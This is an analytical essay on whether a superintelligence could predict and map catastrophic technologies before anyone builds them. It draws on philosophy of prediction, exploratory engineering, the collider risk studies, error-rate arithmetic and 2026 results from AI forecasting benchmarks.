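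Conceptual innovation is one of four sources of unpredictability in MacIntyre's account, according to *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a teaching outline of the book from Dallas Baptist University. The others are people's inability to foresee their own decisions, the way they exploit one another's imperfect knowledge, and pure chance. MacIntyre also lists things people can predict, including the causal regularities of nature. A device's effect on a city depends on those regularities, even if its invention comes as a surprise.

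MacIntyre's forecaster has also invented less than he thinks, because his companion could understand the description of a wheel perfectly and still be unable to make one. In Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the archaeologist David Anthony suggests that carpentry probably delayed the wheel until about 3500 BC. Makers needed wide slabs from thick-trunked trees, and metal tools to cut closely fitting holes and axles. Cast copper chisels became common in the Near East only after about 4000 BC. The proposal depends on people understanding a technology before they can build it.

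Following Popper, the Oxford physicist David Deutsch distinguishes in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) between prediction, which draws conclusions from good explanations, and prophecy, which claims to know what nobody can yet know. In a passage quoted on the personal website noah's notes, he says that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will significantly affect. People in 1900 had not conceived of nuclear power or the internet, so they had no view on how likely either was. On this view, superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 would be prophecy, because they depend on what people will invent in the meantime, including defences.

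But Deutsch also argues, in the same book, that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. This helps the proposal, because if he is right, the laws of nature determine which technologies are possible, whatever researchers happen to discover. His later work on "constructor theory" tries to restate physics as an account of which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. Physics in roughly that form would be useful for mapping possible technologies. His objection to prophecy therefore applies much more to claims about what people will discover and when than to claims about what could exist.

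### A predictor that knows more than the people it watches

One society may already know what another has yet to discover. A chemist from Earth who visited Nielsen's magnesium planet could tell its inhabitants about fire immediately. She would be reporting what she already knew, not predicting the growth of knowledge in any sense that troubled Popper. Similarly, a superintelligence that understood more science than people do could tell them about technologies they had not yet invented, and Popper's argument gives no reason to doubt this.

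Even so, a better-informed predictor may be poor at predicting when an invention will be made. In September 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one about three weeks earlier. American scientists knew the weapon was possible because they had built it, but the date of the Soviet bomb depended on Soviet priorities, industry and espionage.

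People can also react to a prediction, which creates a different kind of limit. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, ask one system to predict whether a second will choose 0 or 1. The second system learns the prediction before it acts, and always does the opposite. Call the prediction P and the action A. The predictor succeeds only if P = A, but the second system's rule is A = not-P, so a successful prediction would have to satisfy

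P = not-P,

which is impossible. More knowledge or computing power would not help the predictor. Nor does the result depend on free will, because a trivial computer program could play the second part. An observer outside the universe could correctly predict the whole episode, including the failed prediction, because the observer's prediction would not be an event to which anyone inside could react.

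A superintelligence would be inside the universe, so the paradox would apply to its forecasts of how people will respond to its announcements. Rummens and Cuypers explain why prediction usually works anyway. Astronomers can calculate Jupiter's orbit because their calculations have no noticeable effect on Jupiter. The same would be true of most entries on a technology map, since a device would do the same damage whether or not anyone had predicted it.

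A warning about a dangerous technology can change whether people build it, and the forecaster would hope that it does. McDonough argues that Marx undermined his own forecast, because capitalists could read about the faults of capitalism and correct them. A warning about a black-ball technology would succeed in the same way. If nobody built the technology, the forecast that somebody would build it would be false, but the claim about its effects would still be true. A prediction can also bring about what it predicts. Rummens and Cuypers describe a system that always does whatever is predicted, so every prediction fulfils itself. Governments that learned in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible behaved more like this system than like Marx's capitalists.

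The limit on self-prediction is harder to escape, though Popper's formal case for it is weak. In 1950 he argued that a physical predictor cannot fully describe its own activity of describing or hold enough information about itself. He also used Kurt Gödel's theorem, which shows that a sufficiently strong, consistent mathematical system cannot prove its own consistency. He suggested that a computer, similarly, could not predict whether it would later be able to determine if its own information was consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a predictor that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which would make its response perfectly predictable. Izolda Takács still regards exact self-prediction as a contradiction, and traces the argument back to Popper. For inventions, Popper's informal point is enough, because a superintelligence that already knew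 its next discovery would have already made it.

A superintelligence might therefore be able to map the technologies that human researchers could reach, but not those that it would later conceive itself. Systems of similar ability would not have this advantage over one another. This limit matters less because the proposal only requires identifying a dangerous technology before it is built. A system that cannot foresee its next idea can still examine the idea once it occurs and decline to build the device. The protection fails if another system of equal ability has the same idea and builds the device without examining it.

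### What the proposal has to predict

"Predicting an invention" can refer to at least three claims: that a particular person or group will make it by a certain date, that a particular thing is physically possible, or that some kind of effect is possible by means nobody can yet describe. The philosophers' arguments apply differently to each claim, and the proposal depends on some of them more than others.

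Popper's argument applies most strongly to forecasts of who will invent something and when, and selective non-development can do without most of these. The inventor's identity hardly matters if the aim is for nobody to build the thing. Kelly (2010) gives a reason to think it matters little anyway. In a chapter on inventions that several people made independently, he quotes a report that at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, along with the report's conclusion that an electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. He thinks that if history started again, similar inventions would arrive in a similar order. This goes further than the evidence, because a list of simultaneous inventions leaves out those that only one person made. But if Kelly is even roughly right, someone mapping technologies could identify which inventions would make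 a dangerous one possible, and so roughly when to worry, without predicting who would invent it.

Claims that a particular thing is possible are the core of the map. In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio signals around the world through three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator. He calculated the height of their orbit from well-known mechanics, and engineers put the first such satellite into place in 1964. Clarke wrongly assumed that the satellites would need human crews, but this did not affect his claim that the system would work. He predicted neither the date nor the builder, so Deutsch would have no reason to call the calculation prophecy.

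It is easier still to predict what an invention will do without knowing how to build it. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel that drew on the chemist Frederick Soddy's work on radium. Scientists already knew that radioactive atoms held enormous amounts of energy, and Wells imagined somebody releasing it, but he had no idea how. His bombs went on exploding for years, and nothing in the novel could have helped an engineer build one. Szilard read it in 1932, the year before his walk. A mapmaker with only Wells's knowledge would have been right to worry about atomic energy, but could not have told anyone which research to avoid.

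Scientists can also rule out effects without knowing any designs. In 1824 Sadi Carnot showed that the efficiency of any heat engine has a limit that depends only on the temperatures between which it works. This limit applies even to engines nobody has imagined yet. Similar results would be more useful than assessing technologies one at a time, because a single result could rule out a particular harm from a whole class of technologies. Physicists have few results this strong about catastrophic harms, and nobody has shown how to get more.

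### Uses that nobody can list

In *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* (2012), Stuart Kauffman, Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil object that nobody can state in advance all the functions that parts of living things might acquire. Their standard example is the swim bladder, which lets fish hold their depth and probably evolved from lungs. Nobody who studied the early lungs could have listed all their later functions, including buoyancy. Kauffman makes the same point about a screwdriver, which can drive screws, open paint tins and wedge doors. No procedure can list all its uses, because new ones appear whenever there is something new to use it on.

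If this is right, a mapmaker could understand every object perfectly and still miss a catastrophic use of one of them. The best reply is that a mapmaker does not need to list uses, because an object's physical effects have limits even if its possible uses are endless. Nobody needs a list of a screwdriver's uses to know that it cannot flatten a city on its own. This reply works well for dangers that depend on how much energy an object contains.

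Triggers are harder to handle in this way. CFCs hold little energy and did their damage by speeding up a reaction that ozone already undergoes. A mapmaker could instead begin with the things civilisation depends on, such as the ozone layer, food crops and the balance between nuclear powers, and ask what could break each of them. A chemist who started from the ozone layer would surely have had a better chance than one who started from refrigerators. The list of things to protect is also much shorter than the list of possible uses, though someone could leave something off it. The method is least helpful where the danger depends on social conditions. Bostrom's imagined technology for tracking submarines would be harmless in a world without nuclear missile submarines, so a mapmaker would have to foresee the politics as well as the sensor.

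### Processes that have to run

The quickest known way to find the outcome of some processes is to let them run. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide, for every computer program, whether it will eventually finish. Suppose an engineer wires a bomb to a computer so that the bomb explodes if the computer's program finishes. A method that could predict, for every possible device, whether it will explode would also solve Turing's problem. A perfect hazard detector for all conceivable machines is therefore impossible, however intelligent its maker.

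Turing's result rules out a single method that works for every case, but people can still settle particular cases. Programmers often prove that particular programs finish, for example. The result is therefore less damaging to the proposal than it sounds. A mapmaker could also add a third category, "undetermined", and treat the cases in it with caution. This would produce more false alarms, which are already a problem for any assessor looking for rare dangers.

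Many systems have predictable totals even though their details are unpredictable. Nobody can follow every molecule in a boiler, but engineers can calculate its pressure. The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere relied on totals in the same way. Unpredictability is a stronger objection where a small event can grow and change everything that follows, as with an evolving organism or a program that rewrites itself. A computer simulation might safely reveal the outcome in some of these cases, but faithfully simulating a dangerous computer program means running it.

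### Facts that only experiment can settle

Szilard could not have deduced from a doubling rule how many neutrons uranium releases, so somebody had to measure it. Physicists now know the underlying laws much better, but they still measure many properties of nuclei because the calculations are so difficult. A superintelligence might calculate more of these properties than people can, but it could not calculate facts that do not follow from any known law, such as the properties of an undiscovered particle.

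A mapmaker who knows that a quantity is missing can make the entry conditional on it, as Szilard's idea of the chain reaction was. If nobody can measure the quantity, the mapmaker can use worst-case values, as the 1946 report on the atmosphere did. Measurement is often safe, since an experiment on a handful of atoms can supply the number without anyone building the weapon. The result may still be dangerous to publish, as Joliot's estimate was.

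Undiscovered physics is a more serious gap because nobody knows which condition to write down. Before Chadwick found the neutron, a list of conditional dangers could hardly have included Szilard's. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists already know the laws governing matter under everyday conditions, and that any particle still to be found must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to affect ordinary objects. If he is right, surprises from new fundamental laws should come mainly from extreme conditions, such as high-energy collisions. But the danger from CFCs involved no new fundamental laws, and nobody has calculated everything that the known laws allow.

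### When the prediction is the invention

Patent law provides a practical test of how detailed a prediction must be to count as an invention. An inventor generally does not have to build anything to get a patent, but the application must describe the invention well enough for someone skilled in the field to make it. Wells's atomic bombs would have failed this test completely, and Szilard's unworkable 1934 application failed it in substance. Clarke came much closer to meeting it. By this test, MacIntyre's claim that prediction is invention holds only for descriptions that a skilled person could follow.

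Anyone carrying out the proposal would have reason to make the descriptions detailed. A warning as general as Wells's would have applied to all of nuclear physics, including the research that led to radiotherapy and medical scans. To exclude that research, a warning in 1934 would have had to single out reactions in which neutrons multiply, which was the idea Szilard was trying to keep secret. More generally, the fewer harmless technologies a warning covers, the more it reveals about the dangerous one.

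The need for accuracy also pushes prediction towards invention. To find out whether a suspected black ball would work, an assessor has to check its mechanism, the quantities involved and the obstacles a builder would meet. Each check removes some false alarms and brings the analysis closer to a design. To know that a technology was catastrophic, and not merely worrying, a superintelligence would often have to work out something close to a usable design for it. It could publish less than that, perhaps only the name of a field to avoid, but by MacIntyre's standard it would already have invented the technology it was advising people not to build.

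## How could a superintelligence map technologies that nobody has built?

The simplest way to map possible technologies would be to list every combination of known components and check each one. Suppose there are a million components, counting materials, devices and processes. The number of ways to choose three of them is

1,000,000 × 999,999 × 999,998 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁷.

A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about five years to check every combination of three. Combinations of four would take over a million years, and combinations of five about 260 billion years, or about nineteen times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would check the combinations of four in sixteen months, but would still need about 260,000 years for the combinations of five.

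Real technologies would be harder to list than this. Most have far more than five parts, and the same parts can do different things in different proportions, at different temperatures or in a different order. Checking a billion combinations a second would also leave only a billionth of a second to work out what each one does, whereas calculating a single chemical reaction can take days. A superintelligence would therefore have to rule out nearly all the possibilities without examining them. Engineers and physicists already have ways of doing this on a small scale.

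### Designing with known physics

Exploratory engineering starts with a goal and asks whether known physics allows any design that reaches it. The term comes from K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for proposing molecular nanotechnology, which would use molecule-sized machines to build things. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes him describing the method as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". Drexler's example is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who showed early in the twentieth century that rockets could leave the Earth.

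Tsiolkovsky's equation, in which ln is the natural logarithm, gives the speed that a rocket gains:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the fuel runs out).

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, allowing for gravity and air resistance, and burning kerosene with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres a second. A single-stage rocket must therefore weigh about 23 times as much at launch as when its fuel runs out. Fuel would make up 96 per cent of its launch weight, leaving very little for tanks, engines and cargo. If the rocket drops an empty first stage on the way, each of its two stages needs a weight ratio of only 4.8, or 79 per cent fuel. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) adds that engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures before anyone could make them. Those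 who studied the problem were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) apply the method to a larger project, sending self-copying probes to other galaxies. They assume that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does and to automate any task they can perform. For the mass of the part that copies itself, they take an upper limit of 500 tons from a cautious 1980 design and a lower limit of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms from a molecular design that nobody knows how to build. They settle on 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. Their limits are 23 powers of ten apart, so the method supports the claim that such a machine is possible far better than any claim about what it would look like.

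Armstrong and Sandberg say that showing a device is compatible with physics is the easy part, and that working out when, how and whether people could build it is much subtler. Hanson, who makes a similar complaint about Drexler, accepts that physics allows advanced nanotechnology but thinks this is consistent with progress continuing at its present rate for centuries. A technology map doesn't need most dates, but without them nobody would know which dangers to worry about first.

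A preliminary design will almost certainly contain mistakes, but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, argue that this need not spoil the conclusion. They repeat an example of Drexler's in which a machine needs five subsystems, such as a motor and a power supply. Engineers have ten options for each, and each option has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. All ten options for one subsystem fail with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so the chance that some complete design works is

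(1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵ ≈ 99.5 per cent.

This figure depends heavily on the options failing independently. If each subsystem also had a 10 per cent chance of meeting some problem that defeated all ten options at once, such as too much friction at that scale, the chance of success would fall to about 59 per cent. The physicist Richard Jones, who writes the blog Soft Machines, accepts in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that Drexler's proposals do not obviously break physical laws. But an objection in another Soft Machines post is that replacing each failed option with the next takes engineers further from the original goal of a machine that could make any combination of atoms chemistry allows.

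Jones's objection matters less for someone looking for dangers, who cares whether any design could cause a certain harm, not which one. The greater difficulty is that one workable design shows that a technology is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every design, including those nobody has thought of. Exploratory engineering is therefore much better at finding catastrophic technologies than at ruling them out.

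A superintelligence could also warn of technologies long before anyone could build them. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward* claims that the science of forty years earlier was enough to conceive and analyse molecular nanotechnology, though not to build it. Drexler co-founded the institute, so this is not a neutral judgement. But its explanation for the delay is plausible: mechanical engineers don't design molecules, and molecular scientists seldom design machines. A superintelligence that knew both fields would not have this problem.

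### Tracing what depends on what

A superintelligence could draw a dependency graph, in which each technology is a point and lines connect it to the things it needs. A technology may need several things together, or any one of several alternatives. A communications satellite needs a rocket, a radio relay and a source of power, but the power can come from solar cells or a nuclear battery. Blocking rockets would therefore prevent the satellite, but blocking only solar cells would not.

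A superintelligence mapping the routes to a dangerous technology would look for the smallest set of steps that would block every route if nobody took them. Engineers who study accidents call this a cut set. If the set were one obscure step with few other uses, people could avoid that step without giving up much else. If every route depended on something as useful as electricity, trying to prevent the technology would be hopeless. The map would also show how many steps were still missing, which would give a rough idea of how much warning people had.

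Ćirković lists existing methods that could contribute, including patent analysis, surveys of experts and "relevance trees", which break a goal down into the things it requires. Because these methods start from what people have already patented or thought of, they could fill in the known part of the graph but little beyond it.

Overlooking a route to a technology can matter as much as overlooking the technology itself. The physicists who doubted the atomic bomb in 1939 knew of the idea but missed the practical route to it. Nielsen describes a related problem, in which discoveries that are only moderately worrying on their own can combine into something much worse. A mapmaker would have to judge each step by the worst thing it helps make possible, which brings back some of the combinatorial problem.

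Simulation could test individual points and lines on the map. A scientist writes down the parts of a system and the laws that govern them, then calculates step by step how the system changes over time. Freitas and Merkle point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that chemists' software can model a molecule whether or not anyone can make it yet. Comparing the software's results with measurements of molecules that people can already make shows how far to trust it.

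Exact simulation becomes impossible on an ordinary computer as the number of particles grows. Describing n interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, takes up to 2ⁿ numbers. That is about a million billion numbers for fifty particles, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for three hundred. Programmers therefore use approximations, though a quantum computer would help with some problems. Approximations are most reliable near the cases they have been tested on, and a black ball may be very different from all of those cases. A simulation also covers only the processes that someone included. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb assumed that lithium-7 would be inert, so even a perfect calculation based on that assumption would have given the wrong yield.

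### Searching backwards from the harm

A superintelligence could start from the loss of something civilisation depends on and work out what it would take to cause that loss. It could do the same for other catastrophic effects, such as a huge release of energy or uncontrolled self-replication.

A device that destroys by releasing energy must either contain the energy or release it from its surroundings. Only a few kinds of energy source could be contained in a device. Chemical explosives turn about one part in 20 billion of their mass into energy. Armstrong and Sandberg, writing about rocket fuel, give about 0.09 per cent for nuclear fission and 0.4 per cent for fusion. Matter and antimatter could in principle convert all of their mass when they meet. Someone looking for a portable device that could destroy a city could therefore skip thousands of chemical mixtures and consider only nuclear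 reactions, antimatter and anything else that stored energy as densely.

To find technologies that release energy from their surroundings, a superintelligence would list the large stores of energy on Earth and ask whether any process could release them and keep itself going. The wartime calculation about igniting the atmosphere was a search of this kind. The method would also have worked on Nielsen's magnesium planet, whose inhabitants have never seen a fire. Magnesium and carbon dioxide can react to form magnesium oxide and carbon, which releases about 810 kilojoules for every 49 grams of magnesium. An inhabitant who knew a good deal of chemistry and asked where the planet's energy was stored would have had reason to suspect the sand before anyone struck a spark, without first having to imagine fire.

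Self-replicating technologies are dangerous because their numbers can grow by doubling. Something that copied itself once a day would number about a thousand after ten days and a billion after thirty. The 500-ton machine from 1980 would take 500 years to copy itself and 5,000 years to reach a thousand. A mapmaker could therefore set aside any replicator that grows more slowly than people could respond, or that needs an ingredient rarely found outside a factory. This leaves a much smaller set of things that copy themselves quickly in the open from common materials and ordinary sources of energy.

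To search backwards from a shared resource, a superintelligence would ask what could change it on a global scale. The atmosphere contains about 3 billion tonnes of ozone, so a gas that destroyed only one ozone molecule for each molecule released would do little unless industry released enormous quantities. A chemist searching backwards from the ozone layer in 1930 would therefore have looked for long-lived gases that could destroy ozone repeatedly and that people had reason to produce in bulk. That would have left only a few families of chemicals to investigate, including chlorofluorocarbons.

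Such tests can greatly shorten the search. If they exclude all but a thousand of the million components, about 8 × 10¹² combinations of five remain. The computer that needed 260 billion years to check the combinations of all million components could check these in a little over two hours.

But a test that shortens the search this much can also miss dangerous combinations. It catches all of them only if every component of each one looks suspicious on its own. Nielsen's combinations of moderately worrying discoveries may not meet that condition, and some ingredients of a catastrophe could look completely harmless. A less selective test would miss fewer dangerous combinations but leave many more combinations to check. If it kept one component in ten, checking combinations of five would take more than two million years.

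The list of effects may also be incomplete. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, but he left out the heat from radioactivity, which was then unknown. A backward search through the energy sources known at the time would have missed the atomic nucleus for the same reason. Geologists, however, thought the Earth must be much older. A superintelligence could treat disagreements like this between good theories as signs that its list was missing something.

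### Ruling out a whole class

A bounding argument shows that no member of a class can cause a certain harm. For example, if a harm requires more energy than chemical bonds hold, no chemical mixture can cause it. Like Carnot's limit on heat engines, a bounding argument covers devices that nobody has imagined, so it is the best available answer to the difficulty of proving something impossible.

Some bounding arguments use evidence from natural events. Physicists feared that particle colliders might create strangelets, black holes that swallow the Earth, or a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that spreads at the speed of light. Cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon and stars have survived. This argument relies on the outcomes of past collisions, so it does not require a complete theory of strangelets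 or black holes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, trace it to a 1983 paper by Piet Hut and Martin Rees about the vacuum.

The strength of this argument depends on how closely the natural collisions resemble the human-made ones. Cosmic rays usually hit something at rest, so whatever they create flies off at great speed. Two beams colliding head-on can leave something slow-moving, which would have more chance to react with ordinary matter. A 1999 study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American machine, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If those collisions produced strangelets, magnetic fields would slow them, newly forming stars would absorb them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The study estimated the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

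This kind of argument would not cover many technologies because nature has never done anything similar, just as no spark had ever touched the sand on the magnesium planet. A bound based on experience covers only conditions that have already occurred, and inventors often try to create new ones.

### How many black balls would get through?

No search would be perfect, and small error rates add up. Suppose that the urn holds 20 black balls and that a superintelligence detects each one with 99 per cent probability, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is

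1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

At 99.9 per cent accuracy for each ball, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. Getting it below one in a thousand would take about 99.995 per cent accuracy.

The superintelligence would also raise false alarms. If it assessed a million technologies and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, its list would contain about 1,000 harmless technologies as well as the 20 real dangers, so only about one in fifty flagged technologies would be dangerous. People might accept this, since leaving everything on the list unbuilt would mean giving up about 0.1 per cent of the technologies assessed. It would be much less acceptable if the false alarms included anything as useful as vaccines or semiconductors.

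A second, equally accurate check could reduce one type of error but would increase the other. If people left a technology unbuilt only when both checks flagged it, false alarms would fall from about 1,000 to about one, but the chance of missing a black ball would rise from 18 to 33 per cent. If they left it unbuilt when either check flagged it, that chance would fall to about 0.2 per cent, but false alarms would double to about 2,000. Accepting more false alarms is the better choice when a miss could end civilisation.

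These figures hold only if misses are independent, which is unlikely. Several black balls might depend on the same unknown process, and a mapmaker that did not know of it would miss them all. Copies of the same AI would share training, theories and a list of components, so they would tend to miss the same things. Even separate teams can make the same omission, as the ozone modellers did with polar clouds, so agreement between teams may be weak evidence that nothing was missed.

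If misses were perfectly correlated, a superintelligence with 99 per cent accuracy would have a 1 per cent chance of missing all 20 black balls and would otherwise find them all. That is lower than the 18 per cent chance of missing at least one if misses were independent, but further checks with the same blind spot would not reduce it.

The accuracy figure may also be misleading. People can test a detector only on dangers they already know, but the dangers that matter most depend on things people don't know. Suppose the detector finds 99.9 per cent of dangers with familiar mechanisms but only half of those with unfamiliar ones. If two of the 20 black balls are unfamiliar, the chance of missing at least one is about 75 per cent, even though the detector would have done almost perfectly in tests on known dangers.

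### What a verdict of "safe" is worth

For each technology that the superintelligence clears, people would have an argument that it is safe, and the argument might be wrong. Ord and colleagues give a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument holds. Suppose that a report gives one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is. The total is

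0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A report that called the catastrophe impossible would leave nearly the same figure, because only the first term would disappear.

One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. An error can also be serious without leading to a retraction. Physicists may well make fewer mistakes, but the RHIC study needed about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of error overall, which is over a million times the risk the study reported.

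In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw in the RHIC study. People can live only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to them whether such disasters were rare or common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by considering when planets like the Earth formed, and found an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. The study's conclusion held, but experts had relied on a faulty argument for it. For the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is that low, almost all that remains to be estimated is the chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind it.

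A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes than people, but it would reduce some kinds more than others. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Kelvin's theory was incomplete, while the Castle Bravo designers had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. Computers are strongest at calculation. But if the chance of failure is one in 10,000 for the theory and one in 1,000 each for the model and the calculation, eliminating all calculation errors would only reduce the total from about 0.21 to 0.11 per cent.

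Independent arguments help much more. If a second argument also has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the two share no weakness, both are flawed only once in a million cases. In the earlier example, the total risk would drop from one in a million to about two in a billion. Similarly, Steven Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes produced at the Geneva collider would evaporate almost at once. If they did not evaporate, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. Even if they could shed their charge, any black hole that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

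The remaining risk matters more when a map contains many verdicts. If a superintelligence cleared a million technologies and each verdict left a one in a million chance of catastrophe, there would be about one black ball among those it had called safe. One in a million would greatly overstate the risk of most inventions. Ord and colleagues consider the worry that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, and reply that without any plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world. The same applies to a new kind of kettle. The formula therefore matters most for technologies that someone had reason to fear before the superintelligence cleared them. Anyone using the map would need to know which those were and how many independent arguments supported each verdict.

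Ord and colleagues also recommend having a "red" team try to show that the danger is real while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively, with the teams repeatedly criticizing each other's work. If a single superintelligence drew the map, copies of it would make a poor red team because they would tend to overlook the same things. The critics would need to be people, or AI systems trained on different data by different methods, and even they would rely on much of the same physics.

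## How well do today's AI systems predict discoveries and find hazards?

Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have tested current AI systems on parts of the work of identifying catastrophic technologies. By late 2026, the best systems forecast news events about as well as the best human forecasters, and an AI had helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859. AI systems were much less reliable at predicting the results of laboratory experiments. They were also finding dangerous flaws in software and encryption, which is the closest existing counterpart to a search for catastrophic technologies.

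### Forecasting events

Most tests of forecasting use the Brier score, the average of

(p − x)²,

where p is the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

If a language model's training data include the answers to a test, it can score well by remembering instead of predicting, a problem called contamination. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, avoids this by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from databases of such things as share prices and armed conflicts. *Foresight Arena* (2026) summarises the early results, in which lower scores are better. Superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public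 0.121, while the best models scored 0.122 when given the market's forecast and 0.136 without it.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the startup Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the answers of several models. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41 per cent of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none, and the institute says only that parity is likely.

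The human forecasts in this comparison are also out of date. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them statistically. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

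ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question, and *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compares their forecasts with that price. By 11 August, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to judge had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after Dominus corrected for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Much of a forecaster's score on these questions therefore reflects how little it worsens the price it was given. Nobody trades on technologies that nobody has thought of, so a mapmaker would have no such price to start from.

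Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a stricter comparison between bots and human forecasters. In spring 2026, it entered 173 bots on 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. A team combining the ten best bots lost to the professionals by an average of 1.25 points a question, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 4.87 to a win of 2.37. A year earlier the bots had lost by 20.03. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which has the newest results, reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

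An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, though, and its questions look only about four months ahead.

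All of this evidence is limited by short forecasting horizons. A 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days, and few tests go much further. Three years after the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score its 169 participants on only 38 near-term questions. AI systems readily answer long-range questions, but their answers can't be scored for years. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking one whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within five minutes it had read the relevant research and put the chance at 7 per cent, a forecast that nobody can score until 2040.

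Testers could avoid the wait by using questions about past events, but the models may then have seen the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* discounts several claims that AI had beaten superforecasters, because the researchers had tested on questions already resolved and information about the outcomes had leaked in. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found no sign that one model knew the answers to its test questions, but could not rule out that training closer to the dates of the events had helped the model search better. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, avoided the problem by having four models from different companies forecast all 104 matches of a tournament played after their training ended. They found that models could differ in calibration and betting decisions even when their predictions did not differ.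 If models from different companies often make the same predictions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason that copies of one AI would make a poor red team.

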